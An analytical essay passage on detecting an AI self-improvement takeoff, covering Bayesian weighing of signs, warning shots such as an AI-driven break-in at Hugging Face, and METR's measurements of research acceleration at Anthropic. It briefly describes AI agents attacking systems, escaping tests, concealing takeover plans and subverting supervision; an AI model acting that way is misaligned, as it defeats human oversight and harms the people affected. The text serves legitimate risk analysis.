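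In the table, the probability of a report when there is no takeoff stays at 0.6, and only the probability of a report during a takeoff changes. The starting probability of a takeoff is again 5 per cent.

| Probability of a report during a takeoff | After a report | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.65 | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| 0.4 | 3.4% | 7.3% |

With the original numbers, in the first row, silence is very reassuring. That seems wrong if much of a takeoff could happen in private. In the second row, a takeoff makes public activity only slightly more probable, so neither a report nor silence changes the estimate much. The second row is probably closer to the truth for public sites such as Moltbook.

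The third row applies if a takeoff would produce agents that are good at hiding. A capable system that wanted to take over might wait until it could succeed. Clumsy public scheming would then suggest that AI was not yet that capable, and silence would be more worrying. But obedient agents could be just as quiet if a company kept its research secret for commercial reasons.

Whichever row a person chooses, viral posts and quiet months can't both raise the probability of a takeoff. Someone who counts every viral post as a sign of takeoff and every quiet month as a sign of concealment isn't learning from either.

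### When weak signs add up

Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 58, which would raise a 5 per cent probability to 75 per cent. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the signs one by one because each proves little by itself.

Treating signs as independent when they share a cause can overstate the evidence. Suppose that a boom in cheap agents always produces the same five signs: crowded websites, strange posts, shared tools, security incidents and worried headlines. Suppose also that none of them appears without a boom, and that a boom has a probability of 0.9 during a takeoff and 0.6 otherwise. All five signs together then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the same as any one of them, because one sign is enough to establish that there is a boom. If the signs were independent, each with a ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio would be 7.6.

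Two signs are closer to independent if it would take different mistakes to explain them away. A surge of activity on a website and an unexpectedly good result from a new model in a private test are better evidence together than surges on two websites full of agents running on the same model.

Missing signs are also evidence. If a sign has a probability of 0.9 during a takeoff and 0.6 without one, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.4, or 0.25. One missing sign of this kind outweighs three that appeared, so a list of only the signs that appeared will exaggerate the case for a takeoff.

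### What a small probability can justify

A 7 per cent chance of a takeoff doesn't justify announcing one, but it might justify preparing for one. A precaution is worth taking when

**probability of a takeoff × loss from being unprepared × share of the loss prevented > cost of the precaution**

Suppose that being unprepared for a takeoff would cost 1,000 units. The table compares three precautions, again with invented numbers.

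| Precaution | Cost | Share of loss prevented | Worth taking above | At 5% | At 7% | At 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve agents' records and keep a response team ready | 1 | 10% | 1% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send outside inspectors into the laboratories | 12 | 20% | 6% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stop training new models for several months | 100 | 50% | 20% | No | No | Yes |

The easiest precaution was already worthwhile before anyone heard about the agents, when the probability of a takeoff was 5 per cent. A report changes what people should do only if it moves that probability past a threshold for action, and a rise from 5 to 7 per cent passes very few. People can therefore argue for better preparation without showing that this week's agents are a sign of a takeoff.

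The thresholds also depend heavily on the assumed loss. If it were 10,000 units, every threshold would fall tenfold, and stopping training would be worthwhile at 2 per cent, even without any sign. People who think that human extinction is at stake often reason this way. The weakest part of this reasoning is its assumption about how much of the loss a pause would prevent. A pause in one country might let a less careful competitor take the lead, which could prevent much less of the loss than expected, or even add to it.

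### Whether warning shots make people act

A warning shot is an event that makes people take a larger future danger seriously without being a global catastrophe itself. It might persuade enough people to act, which Yudkowsky thinks no sign will do. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that we should expect this, because governments find it hard to justify rules against a danger that exists only in forecasts, and much easier to respond to a failure that has already happened.

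Under Elmore's *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, a reader quotes a comment by the writer Gwern, who objects that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition nothing terrible has happened yet, so people can see the same event as a narrow escape or as proof that the danger was exaggerated. Elmore imagines an AI that kills thousands of intensive-care patients. The first reports blame a power cut at one hospital and a faulty update at another, and much of the public has moved on by the time investigators find the real cause. She concludes that people recognise a warning shot only if someone has already explained what it would mean.

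Disasters in other fields have only sometimes led to international agreements. *When have warning shots led to international …* compares several disasters and finds that agreements were more likely when the harm crossed borders and had a clear cause, when governments' interests were aligned, and when a trusted institution and a workable solution already existed. The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986 spread radioactive material across Europe and led to two binding treaties within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Soviet Union had already joined, was available to draft them. The Fukushima accident in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan.

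The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is closer to an ambiguous sign. It released a negligible amount of radiation, officials gave conflicting accounts, and a film about a similar accident had come out twelve days earlier. About 140,000 people left the area. No treaty followed, but the American nuclear industry set up a body to inspect its own plants, and that body became the model for an international one after Chernobyl. So an event that seems to achieve little at first can still have useful effects years later.

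*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post that calls for an immediate halt to developing more capable general AI, lists the criteria an event would have to meet to work as a warning shot. The event has to come early enough and feel sudden, shocking and unexpected. People have to blame AI for it and turn against further development, and someone needs to have a policy ready. The post applies most of these criteria to imagined pandemics, military uses and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that there may never be a warning shot that works.

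The attack on Hugging Face would meet some of the criteria. AI was plainly responsible, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" to the world (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a “Warning Shot” to the World*). Whether people should have found it unexpected is less clear. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* finds it odd that people were surprised, because AI-driven hacking and attempts to escape from tests had already been in the news.

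People also drew opposite lessons from it. Hugging Face had tried to investigate the break-in with a commercial AI model, but the model's safety restrictions blocked the work, so the company switched to a Chinese one. ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises the US president on technology, took this as evidence that restrictions were holding American models back. That report still described the attacking model as unknown, so the policy argument had begun before the public knew which model was involved. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to develop open security tools. Cris Thomas, a security specialist quoted by Muncaster, blamed the people who had designed the experiment and kept it running.

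Some responses favoured caution. In September 2026, Dario Amodei cited the attack when he called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. But such calls may not be enough to end a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models competitors racing to build AGI and finds that a warning shot makes little difference unless it changes what each of them stands to gain or lose, for example by leading governments to impose liability. A warning shot could even speed up the race if a competitor thinks it would be the better winner.

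Pessimists often point to COVID-19, which killed millions of people without leading to thorough preparation for the next pandemic. A reply to *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* argues that this one case isn't enough to show that governments would fail again, because their response depends on factors such as how suddenly the harm arrives and who advises them. *Warning shots* goes further and suggests that leaders might act before any disaster, since a single AI incident could kill them too. The historical cases don't test that idea, because in most of them politicians could wait without risking their own lives.

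### What false alarms cost

At a probability of 7 per cent, about thirteen in fourteen alarms would be false. If governments paused training for several months after every alarm, then at the invented prices in the earlier table, thirteen unnecessary pauses would cost 1,300 units, while the one necessary pause would save 500. At 34 per cent, there would be only about two false alarms for each true one, so pausing would be worthwhile.

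False alarms can also make people less willing to listen. Elmore expects audiences to worry less the second time they hear about a similar AI disaster. If each false alarm made people 10 per cent less likely to respond to the next, then after thirteen they would be only about a quarter as likely to respond as at first. The 10 per cent is invented too, and neither Elmore nor Gwern measures how quickly people lose interest in AI warnings. Gwern's examples suggest that near misses can have the same effect even when the danger was real, because people get used to surviving them.

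Three Mile Island shows that an alarm can be damaging even when it leads to safer practices. Utilities cancelled many planned reactors in the early 1980s, and American regulators approved no new commercial ones until 2012. Other factors may have contributed, but the public reaction to the accident was out of proportion to the radiation released.

An AI incident can be useful even if it frightens no one. A reader of Elmore's post compares AI incidents to plane crashes, which investigators study in detail to prevent the next one, even though everyone already agrees that planes should be safe. Engineers can learn in the same way from a group of agents that broke out of a test, whether or not the breakout was related to a takeoff.

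How people word a warning also affects whether later warnings are believed. If someone says "The singularity has begun" and no takeoff has happened ten years later, the next person to say it will be harder to believe. A warning that only describes what happened, such as "Agents broke into a company and nobody noticed for days", will still be true.

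## Looking where self-improvement would show first

A takeoff of the kind Good described would show first inside the companies that build frontier models. The most useful thing to measure there is feedback strength, which is AI's boost to research divided by the slowdown from harder problems. Acceleration can sustain itself only if this ratio exceeds 1. Nobody has measured it directly, but Cunningham and colleagues put it below 1 in a rough calibration, which also shows which numbers are needed to estimate it.

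### How the estimate works

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on many tests. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for acceleration to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15 per cent more productive.

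The threshold comes from three numbers, whose product has to exceed 1.

- **Return to research.** This is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so the return is 1.
- **Points from better algorithms.** In Epoch AI's data, models gain about 6.5 points each time training computing power grows by a factor of 2.72 (the mathematical constant e), or about 7 points for each tripling. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help just as much.
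- **Research effort from each point.** They have almost no evidence for this number, so they work out how large it would have to be, which is 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15.

The 0.15 is a logarithmic rate, equivalent to an ordinary increase of about 17 per cent. Suppose researchers triple algorithmic efficiency, which adds about 7 points. If each point raises research effort by 17 per cent, effort also triples. That is just enough for the next tripling to come as quickly as the last, even though the problems are harder.

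The estimate of 9 per cent a point starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Feedback strength is then 1 × 6.5 × 0.087 (the logarithmic form of 9 per cent), or about 0.56, close to the earlier example of progress that fizzles.

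Changing one assumption at a time shows how fragile this result is.

| Changed assumption | Threshold per point | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| AI makes research 2 times as productive, not 4 | 15% | 0.28 |
| AI makes research 12 times as productive, not 4 | 15% | 1.01 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 1.18 |
| Research effort grows fivefold a year | 23% | 0.38 |
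| Better algorithms add 4 points, not 6.5 | 25% | 0.35 |

The tenfold figure is an estimate from 2026, and on its own it would raise the result from well below the threshold to above it. But research effort has probably also grown faster than threefold lately, which would lower the result again. The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and people's work is only part of research.

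The 9 per cent is also an average since February 2025, whereas the condition depends on the value of the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think the value of a point has been rising. Two of them, writing in METR's research notes, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. I would use it to organise the evidence, but not to rule out a takeoff.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could collect and share:

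- how much computing power each model since 2024 took to train, which would show how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing
- how research spending divides between staff, data, experiments and running AI for research
- what share of technical advances AI produced, and how well it does alone on real training problems
- how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity in a randomised trial
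- how much more progress managers would expect with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both
- how much new algorithms help models of different sizes.

The randomised trial would most directly test the weakest number in the calculation. A company could give half its research teams a new model and keep the other half on an old one for a few months. If the models were 7 points apart, the threshold would be about a threefold difference in research effort, which is much easier to detect than a 15 per cent difference.

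Companies could also report how researchers divide their time, what share of the research budget goes on computers rather than people, and how often AI subverts its supervision. The last wouldn't help measure acceleration, but it would show whether supervision was keeping up.

### What companies report about themselves

AI companies have published several figures on how much of their own research AI does.

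| Measurement | Company | Latest value found | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | Anthropic | Over 80%, May 2026 | Counts trivial and important lines alike |
| Code merged per engineer per day | Anthropic | 8 times the 2024 level, second quarter of 2026 | More code need not mean more progress |
| Research work that Claude "leads" | Anthropic | 26%, August 2026 | AI rates the work, and the company chooses the method |
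| Agents at work at any one time | Anthropic | About 30,000, August 2026 | Counts activity, not results |
| Share of research computing power spent on running coding models | OpenAI | Up 100-fold in six months, July 2026 | The share must have started below 1% |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of code was in the low single digits before February 2025, and engineers' work has clearly changed a great deal since then. But Anthropic warns that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. An engineer who used to write one careful script may now merge eight, including tools that nobody would have bothered to build before.

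In a note on METR's site, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold rise still implies that coding agents more than double individual researchers' productivity. The company's models needn't improve twice as fast, though, because researchers also have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next.

The 26 per cent comes from Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from AL0, where AI does none of the work, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Claude "leads" at AL4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February. By August, AI led or collaborated closely in more than 90 per cent of it, but had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

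Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such an index and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The share of work led by AI could also rise without AI replacing anyone. If people lead 100 tasks and agents add 35 minor ones that nobody would otherwise have done, AI leads 26 per cent of the total.

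In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI hopes to have an AI researcher by March 2028. Such an intern could save researchers a lot of time, but OpenAI's claim about the intern doesn't include a measurement of how much sooner the next model will arrive.

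### Why faster tasks don't speed up research as much

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The models' improvement is large, and the task is part of AI research, though the result depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was.

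If work like this makes up half of a research project, doing it 52 times as fast makes the whole project slightly less than twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers produce code faster than people can review it.

A company's choice of test cases also affects the results. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Anthropic reports both results and says the first doesn't compare human and AI judgement on equal terms. The first test is more useful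 for comparing models with each other. Opus 4.5 had scored 51 per cent on it five months earlier.

### What outsiders have found

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, but they show that competent engineering isn't enough. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat.

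Cunningham and colleagues describe another experiment, which compared how much agents and people could speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT for the money spent. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, but its returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run. If that run is typical, running more copies of the same agent will help research less than the early results suggest.

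The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. It is based on eleven weeks at the company, with access to data on unreleased models. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

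Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

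METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but stresses how uncertain the estimate is. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes two other reasons for caution: the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

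Anthropic's staff reported much higher productivity gains in informal polls in October. Users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. If research effort had really doubled between those two models, and they were less than about 4.5 index points apart, feedback strength would already be above 1. But METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and one person's gain isn't the whole company's. The gap between 12 and 2 shows that productivity surveys are a poor measure of the speed of progress.

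Outsiders can't check most of METR's evidence, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR was at least able to disclose that material was missing. I think its conclusion deserves more weight than the company's own figures, but less than a result that other researchers could reproduce.

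### Why doubling the speed doesn't settle it

AI can double the pace of progress without setting off a takeoff. Suppose people and growing computing power add 1 unit of progress in every round of development, and each unit of progress in one round adds some more in the next round. The feedback strength is the amount each unit adds. The table shows the progress in each round.

| Feedback strength | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
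|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.71 | 3.44 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.31 | 4.64 | No limit |

In the first row, the speed of progress levels off at twice the original. In the other two rows, it reaches about twice the original in the second round and keeps rising. METR's estimate fits all three. We would have to follow several more generations of models to see whether the speed levels off.

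In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that one could read the data from released models as a single jump at Mythos, with no other change in the trend. He argues that the internal models rule this out. The internal models do make a continuing acceleration more likely, but they cover only a few months, and outsiders haven't been able to test them.

METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. Its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

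### The Epoch index and time horizons

People outside the companies mostly have to rely on the capabilities of finished models. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167 on its index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That increase is close to the steady rate of about 14 points a year that Epoch AI has found since September 2024. This doesn't contradict METR's finding, because Epoch AI tracks the best released model from any company, while METR looked at one company's models, including unreleased ones.

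Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether AI progress had already sped up by fitting several kinds of curve to four measures of it and checking how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The report attributes this to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. So progress can speed up because people find a better technique, even if AI did little to help them find it.

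METR's time horizon, which is easier to picture than the index, is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. The time horizon used to double about every seven months, but lately it has doubled about every four months.

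METR could say only that Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours, and it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks. Fox explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that longer tasks are increasingly expensive to create and check. If a test has only five tasks that take people more than 16 hours, one extra success changes the score on them by 20 percentage points. An apparent leap from 20 to 40 hours could then be due to luck on a couple of tasks. To measure a takeoff, METR would need many tasks that take people weeks or months, preferably ready before any model could do them.

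Todd wrote in May 2026, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that it was too early to tell whether Mythos marked an acceleration. A model can jump ahead of the trend because its developer paid for an unusually large training run, and progress may then return to the old pace with the next model.

### Telling feedback from computing power

Even a perfect measure of ability wouldn't show why ability was improving faster. Suppose a company increases its training computing power fourfold a year and its algorithmic efficiency threefold. Based on the figure of 6.5 index points, the computing power adds about 9 points a year and the efficiency about 7, for a total of 16.

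| | Growth in computing power | Growth in efficiency | Index points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4-fold | 3-fold | 16 |
| More computing power | 12-fold | 3-fold | 23 |
| Better algorithms | 4-fold | 9-fold | 23 |

The last two rows would produce identical charts. In the first, the company bought or rented more chips. In the second, AI may have helped find better algorithms, or the company may have hired more researchers. Telling these apart requires internal records of staff and computing power. METR could study those records at Anthropic, but the public can't.

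Pauses in training also make the trends harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped training its main internal model after the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose a company usually gains 14 points a year but stops training for two months. It gains only 4.7 points in the half-year that includes the pause and 7 in the next, so its progress seems to have become 50 per cent faster when it has only returned to its usual rate. Holding back a finished model causes a similar problem, because the company's public progress seems to stop and then jumps on the day of release.

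Researchers studying these trends should record both when each model finished training and when it became publicly available. A pause makes a flat chart less reassuring, because the lack of growth may reflect a decision to stop rather than weak feedback.

### Forecasts of the turning point and signs that come late

In September 2026, more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on how near the turning point might be. They wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI could automate research projects that take months. Clark had already estimated a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help.

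These forecasts deserve attention because some of the forecasters can see unpublished results. But the forecasts are about AI's future abilities, and even full automation wouldn't guarantee a feedback strength above 1. An earlier survey, from August 2025, covered acceleration more directly. Experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029, and people with strong forecasting records gave 8 per cent.

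In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed using economic statistics to test whether a singularity is approaching. His tests include whether productivity growth is speeding up and whether capital, such as computers and machines, is taking a rising share of national income. Most of the results at the time counted against an approaching singularity.

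A company can't pass such tests by choosing a flattering benchmark. But as with Christiano's test, their results would come late. A laboratory might double the speed of its research in January, finish a much better model in autumn and sell it to firms that take another year to reorganise around it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. AI research sped up during the same period, at least at Anthropic.

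### Thresholds set in advance

People are less likely to explain away a result, or to read too much into it, if they have agreed beforehand what would count as evidence. The thresholds below are suggestions, and no company or government has adopted this set.

| Threshold | What crossing it would show | Who could verify it |
|---|---|---|
| AI leads more than half of a company's research work, judged by people on a random sample | Extensive automation, but not acceleration | Outside auditors with access to work records |
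| The time horizon doubles in under two months, three times in a row, on a test with enough long tasks | Much faster progress in ability, from any cause | METR or a similar tester |
| In randomised trials, two new models in a row each raise research effort by more than 15% per index point | Feedback probably strong enough to sustain acceleration for now | Outside researchers who help to design the trials |
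| Progress speeds up over three generations of models after allowing for growth in staff and computing power | Self-sustaining acceleration under way | Evaluators with full access to training records |
| Productivity growth across the economy doubles and stays there for two years | Large economic effects, possibly after a takeoff | Statistical offices |

I would give the fourth threshold the most weight, because it is closest to the definition of self-sustaining acceleration. But crossing it wouldn't prove that AI would reach superintelligence within a year, because the gains could stall or stay narrow. The third threshold could give an earlier warning, but its reliability would depend on how well a trial of a few months represented the whole research process.

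Anthropic's experience shows that a threshold also needs an exact rule for deciding when a company has crossed it. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

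In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further after reading the November assessment, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

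With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, whether the company has crossed a threshold of 2 depends on the rule. It hasn't if the central estimate must exceed 2, but it has if a figure above 2 only needs to be plausible. If the whole interval must lie above 2, the company could be well past the threshold before anyone had to act. The second rule makes more sense for triggering a closer inspection, and a stricter one for stopping training, which costs far more.

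Better measurements would narrow the interval and make the choice of rule matter less. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* recommends larger staff surveys with clearer questions and more precise answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier warning. The company should also choose the tests, the comparison period and how to treat unreleased models before it sees the results. Otherwise it could report 1.4 or 1.9 from much the same evidence, depending on whether it included other developers' models.
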